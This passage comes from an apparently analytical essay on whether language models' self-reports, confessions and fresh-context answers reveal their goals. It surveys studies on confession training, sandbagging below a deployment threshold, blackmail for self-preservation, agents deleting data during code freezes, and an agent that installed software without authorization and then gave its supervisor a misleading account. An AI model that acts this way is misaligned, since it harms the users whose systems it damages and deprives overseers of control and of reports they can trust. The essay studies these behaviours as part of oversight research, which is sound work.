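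To look for an unspoken influence, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the activations of another model, Llama-3.2-3B, that encoded which option the expert had named. Erasing it changed the probabilities for the first word of the explanation, but only by 0.28 percent as much as altering the expert's opinion in the prompt did. Eftekharizadeh then fitted a second pattern using scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about the expert. Erasing this pattern had 61 to 76 percent as much effect as erasing the first. Most of the small change therefore seems to have come from disturbing the model rather than from removing the expert's opinion. The opinion could still have influenced the explanation through another part of the network.

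Whether the expert's opinion had a hidden effect matters little to someone reading the explanation, because the explanation doesn't mention the expert either way. It matters more to a developer who wants to train models to disclose what influenced them, because a model that already uses the information when it writes an explanation may only need to learn to state it.

An explanation that omits a cue can be incomplete without being invented, because the reason it gives may also have contributed to the answer. For example, the expert's opinion might have led the model to notice a real argument for the wrong option, and that argument might have helped change its answer.

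### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation may be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether explanations help people and other models predict what a model will say. A judge saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the judge might see the model say that a cheetah could not outrun a car, then predict whether it would say the same about a sports car. The judge made predictions with and without the model's explanation.

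Explanations written after the answer improved the accuracy of two judging models about as much as chains of thought did. The weaker judge gained an average of 31.5 percentage points from the explanations and 30.2 from chains of thought, while the stronger judge gained 15.6 and 14.9. In a smaller study, people also made more accurate predictions when they could read GPT-4's explanations.

Explanations could produce these gains without being faithful. An explanation shows what the model will say about cheetahs and cars, and the model will probably rely on the same facts when it answers the next question. Some of the gain may also come from judges being more willing to guess when they have an explanation. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5 percent on one set of yes-or-no questions, apparently because judges could decline to make a prediction.

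Hong and Roth tested fairly old models and compared having an explanation with having none. To apply Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outsider, they would also need to give the judges a different model's explanation of the same answer. If that explanation helped just as much, the benefit would come from general knowledge about the topic.

The related questions also varied the subject matter rather than a hidden influence on the model. Someone who read the explanations in Eftekharizadeh's experiment would learn how the models could argue for a wrong option, but would have little reason to expect the models' answers to change if the expert named a different option.

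## When does a report add evidence beyond the behaviour?

An agent that deletes data during a code freeze may say afterwards that it put finishing the task first. How much evidence this report adds beyond the deletion itself depends on whether an agent that had merely lost track of the freeze would have said the same.

Witnesses raise a similar difficulty. Two people who separately describe the same getaway car are more convincing than one, but not if the second is passing on what she heard from the first. The usual way to express the difference is conditional independence. Let G mean that a model has a certain goal, B that it shows a behaviour the goal makes more likely, and R that it reports the goal. The report and the behaviour are conditionally independent if

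P(R, B | G) = P(R | G) P(B | G)

and if the same equation holds for models without the goal. In words, once we know whether a model has the goal, learning what it did does not help us predict what it will say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the same condition for two witnesses, and explains that the fact they testify about "screens off" each testimony from the other.

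### How reports and behaviour come to agree

A goal can influence both what a model does and what it says about itself. If the goal were the only link between the behaviour and the report, the two would be conditionally independent given the goal. But when the action is in the context, it can also influence the report. In self-attribution bias, for example, a model rates a patch differently when it wrote the patch itself.

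The same cause can also shape both the behaviour and the report. An urgent prompt might make an agent skip a check and later say that speed mattered most, even though it has no lasting preference for speed. Training could have a similar effect. If developers reward a model for sounding confident, it may act without asking for approval and also describe itself as decisive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) points out that when two events share two causes, holding one fixed leaves the events correlated through the other. So even among models with the same goal, those whose training made them bolder might both act and talk more boldly. Hiding the action from the model before asking about it stops the action from influencing the report, but leaves common causes in place. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), some self-reports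 still matched behaviour from a separate session, while others no longer did.

When judges rate a model's behaviour, their ratings can agree with its self-report because the same influence shaped both. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness agreed with judges' ratings of their behaviour, even after the researchers controlled for countable features of the text. The paper suggests that both may reflect a standard, learned in training, of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The researchers could measure verbosity by counting words, and models' self-reports of it hardly predicted the length of their replies. The correlation was 0.12, though 25 models are too few for a precise estimate.

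### Independent measures should still correlate

Reports and behaviour can be conditionally independent and still be related across models. Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10 percent of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, and neither infects the other.

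Each actor is therefore ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 percent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 percent. The food accounts for the whole difference. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

A goal can play the same part as the food. If R and B are conditionally independent, the amount by which their joint probability exceeds what chance would produce is

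P(R, B) − P(R) P(B) = P(G) [1 − P(G)] × [P(R | G) − P(R | not G)] × [P(B | G) − P(B | not G)].

In a mixed group of models, where some have the goal and some don't, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour is zero only if at least one of them does not depend on the goal at all. A researcher who finds no correlation should therefore suspect that one of the measures is useless or that something is masking the connection. Ideally, the goal accounts for the whole correlation.

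### What copying does to the evidence

An invented example shows how quickly the evidence from a report shrinks when a model bases the report on its behaviour. Suppose that 20 percent of models have a particular goal. A model shows the behaviour with probability 0.8 if it has the goal and 0.2 if it doesn't, and an independent report names the goal with the same probabilities. The behaviour is then four times as likely in a model with the goal, so observing it raises the probability that the model has the goal from 20 to 50 percent.

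Now suppose that with probability c the model merely repeats in its report what the behaviour suggests, and otherwise reports independently. After the behaviour, a copied report names the goal whether or not the model has it. The likelihood ratio of the report, which is how many times more probable it is if the model has the goal, becomes

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

| Probability of copying (c) | How often report and behaviour agree | Likelihood ratio of the report | Probability of the goal after both |
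|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Models' reports match their behaviour more often as the reports become less informative. A researcher who measured only this agreement would rate the models that always copied as the best reporters. A developer who treated every report as independent would get 80 percent in each row.

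If a model shows the behaviour but denies the goal, it cannot have been copying. So in this example a denial, unlike an agreement, is equally strong evidence for any value of c below 1 (when c is 1, denials never happen). It brings the probability back down from 50 to 20 percent. Real denials are often weaker evidence, because a model trained to present itself as well behaved may deny a bad goal whether it has one or not.

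### A case where the truth was known

Researchers seldom know a model's true goal, so they can rarely check the equation directly. They can come closer when the report concerns a fact they control. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol 100 artificial logs of an agent's work. In each log, one search had returned some data, but the broader search needed to answer the user's question had never come back. The model had to answer the question and then, in the same output, add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

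The results were missing in all 100 logs. The model mentioned this in both its answer and its record for the same 30 logs, and in neither for the other 70. If the two mentions had been conditionally independent, they would have occurred together in about 9 logs (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). In 70 of the records, the model wrote that nothing remained open. Yet when Rocchia asked it directly whether any search had left data missing, it said yes for every log.

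Rocchia offers several explanations. The model may have copied its answer into the record, the gap may have been easier to notice in some logs, or the instructions for the record may also have shaped the answer. The judges that classified the two texts also ran on the same model and could have shared errors. Shared errors seem unlikely to explain much, because Rocchia read 48 answers and agreed with the judge on 46 of them about whether the gap was mentioned at all. The comparison was exploratory and covered only one model.

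Adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt, with no record, had a larger effect. Answers that left out the gap fell from 73 to 9, although most answers still relied on the old data.

### When an independent report is worthless

To add evidence, a report also has to depend on the goal. The encyclopedia's article on coherentism describes a proof by Erik Olsson that if neither of two conditionally independent testimonies makes a claim more probable by itself, the two together don't either, so agreement can only strengthen evidence that already exists.

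A model's confession is weaker evidence if the model also confesses to things it does not do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions about each. Two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5 percent. At a false-confession rate of 20 percent, even if Llama always confessed to a trait it had, a confession would be only five times as likely with the trait as without it, a likelihood ratio of 5. At 2.5 percent, the ratio could be at most 40. These rates are rough because there were only 40 questions per trait.

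A detailed confession is not necessarily better evidence. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model gave a specific, misaligned-sounding confession that matched no quirk researchers had implanted. The model's stated goals shared a general theme of maximizing engagement and data, but the details depended largely on the question.

### Training a model to confess

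Developers can try to reduce both false confessions and false denials by training models to report honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it for a confession, which is a second output about that answer. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

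A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, judged by how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is, and whether it covers the uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep any reward it got by cheating and gain more by admitting it. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions this way 25 percent of the time, on examples separate from the ordinary tasks.

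OpenAI tested the trained model on evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating and making up facts. Averaged over these evaluations, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4 percent.

The 4.4 percent is the average share of all responses, including compliant ones, in which the model broke instructions and did not confess. It is not the share of violations that went unconfessed. If the model had broken instructions in 80 percent of responses, it would have failed to confess to 5.5 percent of its violations. If it had broken them in only 10 percent, it would have failed to confess to 44 percent. OpenAI also states that the model was very likely to confess when it misbehaved, so the first case is presumably closer to the truth, but the 4.4 percent alone does not show this.

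The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes the unconfessed cases as ones where the model broke a rule "and then hid it". But OpenAI itself attributes almost all of them to genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake.

### Does honesty pay when nobody can check?

A model could in principle learn to fool the confession judge just as it learns to fool the judge of its main answers. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. A model that rigged a programming test can point to the line of code that did it, and a judge can check that line more easily than it could find the problem unaided. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as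 the judge accepts it more than half the time.

One of OpenAI's experiments supports this. During training, a weak judge that was bad at counting words scored both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures to comply.

The same calculation shows where the method could fail. Suppose a model leaves a subtle flaw in a long research report. If the judge would accept a claim that nothing is wrong 99 percent of the time, but would understand and accept an honest explanation of the flaw only 95 percent of the time, the model scores higher by denying the flaw. A model might also score well by confessing a few small faults to a judge that never noticed the serious one. We can't tell from word counts whether this happens, because a judge can easily check an admission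 about them.

OpenAI reports that the training works without labels showing whether the model complied, which lets developers use it on a much wider range of tasks. But measuring how well the training worked still requires knowing whether the model complied. The low rate of unconfessed violations comes from evaluations where the researchers could identify the violation, and may not hold where they can't.

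The ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour would favour models that misbehave and don't confess, as well as models that behave well. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cautions that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make it worse at that work. It instead puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the main model writes. This protects the main model, but a reporter that reads the finished answer can still base its report on that answer.

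### An accurate confession can leave out the motive

In OpenAI's main example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it correctly marked the word-count instruction as not followed.

The admission is useful to a user who would not have counted the words. But anyone could have found the failure from the letter alone, and the admission does not explain why the model added the numbers. OpenAI interprets them as an attempt to trick the grader. In OpenAI's paraphrase, the confession describes a failed attempt to meet the counts, so it admits to breaking the rule but not to deception. In its chain of thought, the model had noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate, which fits either reading.

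Barak and colleagues found a clearer case in a newer training run. One evaluation tested for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, using a prompt which warned that the developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 percent. On most evaluations, training made the model more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective, but on this one it seemed to make the model less likely to do so. The researchers read the confessions and found that in most of the apparent failures to confess, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the threshold.

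They call these cases borderline, which is fair if the aim is to check whether the answers were right. But someone trying to learn the model's goal needs the missing reason, since the transcript already shows the wrong answers. Testing whether the scores rise when the warning is removed from the prompt would give better evidence of the motive than another confession.

Barak and colleagues also tested whether a monitor, a system that checks a model for particular behaviours, works better when it reads confessions or chains of thought. Many of the tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In those tests, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought. This is unsurprising, because the training rewards models for reporting broken instructions, and a model influenced by a hint may not have broken any.

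A confession could still contain more than the transcript shows. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can use the activations from its original answer, including any reasoning it never wrote down. They suggest testing whether it does by comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's, but they had not yet run this test. If the model were equally accurate about both, its confessions would probably be based on the text, and a separate model could write them just as well.

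## Does asking in a fresh context restore independence?

A model can't base its report on an action it can't see, so a fresh context (a new conversation with no record of the action or of any earlier report) seems like the natural place to ask about goals. For example, after an agent has deleted a database during a code freeze, a developer could open a new conversation with the same model and ask how it weighs finishing a task against obeying a restriction. If the answer fits the deletion, the model can't have got it by reading the deletion command.

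A fresh context still leaves common causes in place, such as the model's training. Both conversations may also begin with the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's first message.

Even in a fresh context, a badly worded question can reveal the action to the model. For example, "Would you ever delete a database during a freeze?" can suggest what happened, or at least what the questioner is worried about. A general question about speed and restrictions reveals less.

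Some products save notes from one session and load them into the next. A conversation that starts with such notes isn't a fresh context, even if it looks new to the user, and the notes can pass on an influence that isn't mentioned in them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar effect in reasoning text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, pasted part of the reasoning after the question, and let the model continue from there 100 times. The more reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model tended to give the professor's answer. An agent's summary of its own work might pass on a bias in the same way.

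### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much difference a separate conversation makes. They gave eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, questionnaires about what they intended to do, and then tested what the models did. The test took place either in the same conversation or in a new one with the same temperature, random seed and system prompt but no record of the questionnaire.

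The model took four tests. For risk-taking, it played a card game in which it was told that some cards carried penalties and decided how many to turn over. For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, read an opposing opinion and answered again, and the team counted how often it switched. For honesty, it answered factual questions, and the team checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and how its confidence changed on review. The fourth test was a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly someone links social groups with stereotypes.

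The questionnaires followed the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that attitudes, perceived social pressure and a sense of control shape people's intentions, which in turn shape what they do. The questions named the exact behaviour, such as turning over cards carefully in this game. Each questionnaire had two versions describing opposite policies, for example judging independently and deferring when unsure. Combining the two versions with three temperatures, three seeds and three system prompts gave 54 runs for each model on each test. The team calculated the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across each model's runs, then pooled the results across models. It also checked how closely reports matched between the two arrangements, and how closely behaviour matched.

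| Correlation in Kocielnik and colleagues | Report with behaviour, one conversation | Report with behaviour, two conversations | Reports across the two arrangements | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

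Separating the conversations eliminated the correlation for sycophancy and reduced it by a fifth for honesty. The correlation for risk-taking was already weak, and its drop could be due to chance.

The last two columns help explain the sycophancy result. The models described themselves in much the same way in both arrangements, but how often they gave way in one was unrelated to how often they did in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour. When a model evaluates a policy, such as deferring when unsure, it tends to adopt that policy while the text stays in its context. An auditor who ran both parts in one conversation would have mistaken this influence for the model predicting its own behaviour.

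For honesty and sycophancy, behaviour shifted between conversations while reports stayed stable. The team presents this as a general pattern, but for risk-taking and implicit bias, behaviour was more stable than reports. Priming doesn't fully explain the sycophancy results. In Qwen3 235B, behaviour in the two arrangements correlated at −0.96, so the runs with the most sycophancy in one had the least in the other. If the questionnaire had simply stopped influencing the model, the correlation should have been near zero.

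When the team pooled the tests for each model, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. Llama's correlation was 0.38 within one conversation, so sharing a context can also obscure a connection. In the other nine models, the correlation across separate conversations was negative or indistinguishable from zero, which the team describes as a collapse. Qwen3 235B fell the most, from 0.72 to −0.14. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 were already below zero within one conversation, so they had no positive correlation to lose.

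### What the remaining correlations mean

On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes went on to show more of them, whether or not both were measured in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to training, which may have taught models to voice good intentions without changing their underlying associations. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because all 54 runs of a model use the same trained parameters. Something else must have made the runs differ.

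A correlation that survives a fresh context may come from a shared goal, but it may also come from the system prompt, which began both conversations, or from the scoring. The team adjusted the sign of the behavioural scores to match the policy in each version of the questionnaire. Depending on how the team did this, a fixed difference between the versions could create a correlation even if the model's behaviour never changed.

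A correlation near zero is just as ambiguous, because a model might have a single stable tendency and report it accurately in every run, leaving no differences between runs to correlate. The team did find that differences between models in what they reported correlated with differences in what they did, so the questionnaires provided some information even where they failed to predict how a single model's behavior varied between runs.

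The team also gave each model the same character description in both conversations, using 30 personas. This made the model's reports more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and test. Models that had failed to predict their behaviour across conversations still failed, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A model that gives the same answer in several fresh contexts may only be playing the same character each time.

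In every run, the model reported on itself before it acted, so the experiment tested whether a model's self-report influences its later behaviour. A developer questioning an agent about a deletion has the opposite concern, that the agent's behaviour influences its report. The two effects may differ in strength, because a model can act on an intention it has stated, whereas it has to account for a deletion it has already made.

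No published experiment appears to have asked models about their goals after an action both in the same conversation and in a fresh one. Khullar and colleagues came closest by having models rate the same action in both kinds of conversation. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions when the patch appeared to be its own. But a model could misjudge a patch and still describe its goals correctly. Kocielnik and colleagues advise collecting self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions, which is sensible for now, but their results don't show how much this would help when the action comes first.

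### Six ways of asking

Moving the question to a fresh context removes the deletion from the model's context, along with the task, the user and any pressure the model was under. If the model then describes its priorities differently, any of these changes could be the reason. Researchers can narrow down the cause by asking the question in several ways that differ in as few respects as possible.

| Way of asking | What the model can read | What it helps to isolate |
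|---|---|---|
| After the action, in the same conversation | The task, its action and the result | Nothing by itself, but the other answers can be compared with this one |
| In a fresh context | The question and any standing instructions | What the model says about itself without this task |
| In a fresh context, with the transcript shown as another agent's | The same events, as someone else's work | The effect of the action being its own |
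| In a branch from just before the action | The task up to that point | The effect of the situation, without the action |
| After a substituted action | The task and a different action in its own turn | The effect of which action is visible |
| By having another model read the transcript | The same events | What an outsider can infer |

Even in the original conversation, the answer can depend on how someone asks. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that read some ordinary technical material, then installed software without authorization and tried to gain higher privileges. It first told a supervising agent that the process had failed because a necessary component was missing. In a later structured debrief, it described the same events much more explicitly as a breach of policy. The paper recommends structured questions for this reason, though the questions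 may themselves have suggested that the agent had breached policy. This single incident doesn't show which account was closer to the cause.

#### Branching before the action

To ask from a branch, a developer saves the conversation just before the deletion and makes two copies, then asks the agent about its priorities in one and lets it carry on with the task in the other. The agent answers before any deletion has happened, and the copy that carries on never sees the answer, so the answer and the deletion can't influence each other. Both copies still contain the freeze notice, the failed queries and the user's impatience. Comparing this answer with one given after the deletion shows how much seeing the action changed it.

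If S is the saved state, the software draws the report and the behaviour separately from it, so

P(R, B | S) = P(R | S) P(B | S).

This is independence given the state, but an evaluator wants the report and the behaviour to be independent given the goal G. The state includes everything in the prompt, so even among models with the same goal, an urgent request can still affect both the report and the behaviour.

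Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied beliefs rather than goals. They tested whether a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, could account for many separate answers. In one of three subject areas, a model read a patient's details and answered 16 questions that all depended on whether the patient had kidney disease. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They assumed that the answers were independent of one another once this number was fixed, estimated it from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest.

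For the most capable models, these predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, so there was little sign of a second common cause. But a bias that pushed all the answers in the same direction would be hard to distinguish from the belief itself, because one number could represent both.

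Smolin and Wilder also let models reason for a while, then branched the conversation and asked the models for their beliefs separately in each branch. The beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning. An answer from a fresh context, where none of that reasoning took place, may therefore describe a different belief from the one the model acted on. If goals shift in the same way, it is better to ask about them in a branch than in an empty conversation.

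Asking in a branch still adds a question to the context, so it faces the objection Shkolnikov raised against interrupting guessing games to ask for the secret.

#### Showing the transcript as someone else's

A researcher can present the transcript as another agent's work so that the model sees the action without favoring it as its own. Changing the label was enough in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues but made little difference with code, so a careful researcher would both relabel the transcript and move it into a user's message.

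The question also has to change, from "what were you trying to do?" to "what was this agent trying to do?". A model may treat the first as a request to justify itself, so even with the same information, its answers to the two might differ for reasons that have little to do with ownership. The answer to the second question is a reader's inference about an agent with the same parameters, and no longer quite a self-report.

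#### Swapping the action

A researcher can also edit the transcript so that the agent appears to have asked for approval instead of deleting the database, and then ask about its priorities. If the agent answers that it put speed first when the transcript shows the deletion, but caution first when it shows the request for approval, it is inferring its priorities from the action in the transcript.

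But a model may respond oddly to text it would not have written. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models can blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and picked others with the desired meaning from many continuations the model generated from the same point. The sentences the researchers wrote had no effect on the model's immediate plan 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for those the model generated. The model's sentences also reduced blackmail much more, in some cases entirely, while most of the other insertions barely changed how often it happened.

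A substituted command may be harder for an agent to ignore than a stray sentence in its reasoning, because the command's result follows in the transcript. Still, the safest substitute is an action the model itself took in another run from the same point.

#### Asking another model

An agent's report of its goal adds nothing to the transcript if another model can read the transcript and describe the goal equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) made the comparison that Hong and Roth had left out, by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the models' own explanations were more useful than the replacements for predicting their behaviour. This was also true of Gemma 3, which does not write separate reasoning first, so access to such reasoning can't explain the whole advantage.

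*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour or another model's, and found no consistent advantage of this kind. Success depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether the behaviour was its own.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the advantage comes from shared knowledge rather than from access to the original computation. A model's explanation contains facts and standards that the model will probably use again, while a model from another family may reach the same answer for different reasons. Training one model on another's behaviour could make up for that difference. On this view, a model's explanation can be better than an outsider's even though the model constructed it entirely afterwards.

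A fresh context without the transcript removes the most information about the earlier exchange, and may leave the model with too little to give an informative report. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct reports about how they would behave in a described situation had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, so independence alone does not make a report informative.

### Two actions from one state

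Resampling from an identical state can show that a model's reports follow its actions, even when its true goal is unknown. The numbers in this example are invented. An agent is working during a code freeze and has finished reasoning about its next step. The software saves the conversation at that point and continues it 1,000 times. The agent deletes the database (action X) in 400 runs and asks for approval (action Y) in the other 600. In every run, the developer then asks the agent whether it was putting speed first (goal G). It says yes in 85 percent of the runs with X and 20 percent of the runs with Y.

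| | Reports goal G | Does not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the database (X) | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Asks for approval (Y) | 120 | 480 | 600 |

The agent's reports match its actions in 820 of the 1,000 runs, and the correlation between them is 0.64. To someone who saw only the finished transcripts, the agent would seem to have cared about speed in some runs, acted on that and honestly said so.

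That can't be what happened. As in the secret-choice game, the runs were identical until the software drew the first token of the action, so any goal the agent had at that point was the same in all 1,000 runs. The gap of 65 percentage points must have arisen afterwards, once the deletion or the request for approval was in the context. The agent gave the wrong answer in 540 runs if it was putting speed first before it acted, and in 460 if it wasn't.

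The 60 deletion runs in which the agent denied the goal had the same goal as the other 340. If the command and its result were the same in all 400 runs, the replies differed only because of random sampling. A single reply may not be the one the model rated most probable. Shkolnikov showed two models a log and measured whether they gave a higher probability to the true or the false answer to a question about it. In most cases the true answer was more probable, but where the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one sampled reply in five was false. Researchers should therefore compare how often a model gives each answer, or measure the probabilities directly, instead of relying on one reply.

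Asking the agent in a branch from the same state, before it acts, would show which action had shifted its reports. If 30 percent of its replies in that branch say that speed comes first, then seeing the deletion raised that figure by 55 points and seeing the request for approval lowered it by 10. The reports after the deletion would then be a much worse guide to what the agent would have said before acting than the reports after the request.

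The example doesn't show whether the agent acquired a goal by acting. After writing a deletion command, the agent might go on to behave as though speed came first. Its report would then be true by the time it was made, but it still wouldn't explain the deletion. Researchers could check this by giving both groups of runs another task, without asking any questions, and comparing how many shortcuts the agent takes in each group.

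When the software saves the conversation also matters. If it does so before the agent reasons, the agent may write in one run that only the deadline matters and in another that the freeze must hold, and those sentences could reflect or create a real difference in goals before the action. If it saves the conversation after the reasoning, the action may be nearly settled, and the rarer action might occur only a few times in a thousand runs. Raising the temperature would produce it more often, but researchers would then be studying the agent under settings that its users don't have.

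Resampling can also test whether a goal that a model states before acting influenced the action. In the blackmail scenario, the models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues removed such sentences and let four models continue, repeating this until the idea no longer reappeared, which took only about one to four attempts. This hardly changed the models' final decisions, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. They conclude that the talk of survival was closer to a rationalization than a cause, even though it came before the act. However, a model can be influenced by a goal that it doesn't write down, and the prompt still contained the threat to its survival.

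## What can a model say about itself when it cannot see what it did?

An agent questioned in a fresh context can't explain a deletion it has no record of. It can only predict how it would act when a restriction blocks a task. That prediction is hard because it covers many situations that differ in ways the question doesn't specify.

An answer such as "I would ask before deleting anything" could come from general writing about AI assistants, or from statements that developers add about how their assistant should behave, whether or not the model would ask. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's prediction with both its behaviour and an outsider's prediction, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared readers of the job file with people who had never seen it.

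### Itself or AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar made both comparisons in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models, the latter with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when the user objected, and asked the model to predict those rates. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model could identify the subjects in which it gave way most.

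| Average correlation with a model's behaviour | Its prediction about itself | Its prediction about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The correlation was only 0.04 partly because Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, and Blandfort and Pawar score a constant answer like this as zero. When they asked models which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22.

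Seeing the exact questions helped models predict their own behaviour, but they did about as well when asked about AI agents in general. Other models' averaged predictions did better still, partly because averaging removes some of the noise. A fairer test compares one model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of other models. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively.

On a test of exam knowledge, the same subjects were hard for different models, and only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so there was little to know about any one model in particular. Models differed much more on two evaluations of whether agents keep to a policy. On these, when the exact questions were shown, asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour better than asking about agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But other models' answers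 about themselves predicted its behaviour about as well as its own did.

First-person wording changed the answers in one way, by making them more favourable to the model. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description put their own rates an average of 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models were given the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models rated themselves higher. A developer who wants to know how often an agent might override a code freeze would probably learn at least as much by asking it about capable agents in general as by asking it about itself.

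A record of a model's past behaviour also helps, but it helps a different model more. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates under other conditions, the correlation was 0.19. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same records of other models, the correlation was 0.28. Frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, though the data do not rule out a small improvement.

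### Asking about traits

Personality questionnaires cover broad traits rather than rates. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models standard human personality questionnaires and then a set of tasks. One task was the card game that Kocielnik and colleagues later used to compare one conversation with two. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that studies of people suggest, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had no clear effect on its sycophancy. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction.

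Departing from human patterns does not by itself show that a model lacks self-knowledge, because traits such as extraversion may not describe well how models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tried to avoid this problem by writing 300 items about things AI assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and 151 people rated samples of the models' replies to ordinary prompts.

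Averaged over five traits, the models' self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09. The ratings did contain information, since people's ratings correlated at 0.51 with those from a panel of judging models. The correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. For caution, the trait people rated most reliably, it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

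The self-descriptions were also stable, correlating at 0.965 or more between runs, so getting the same answer in many fresh contexts is little evidence that the answer is true.

### Predicting a single reply

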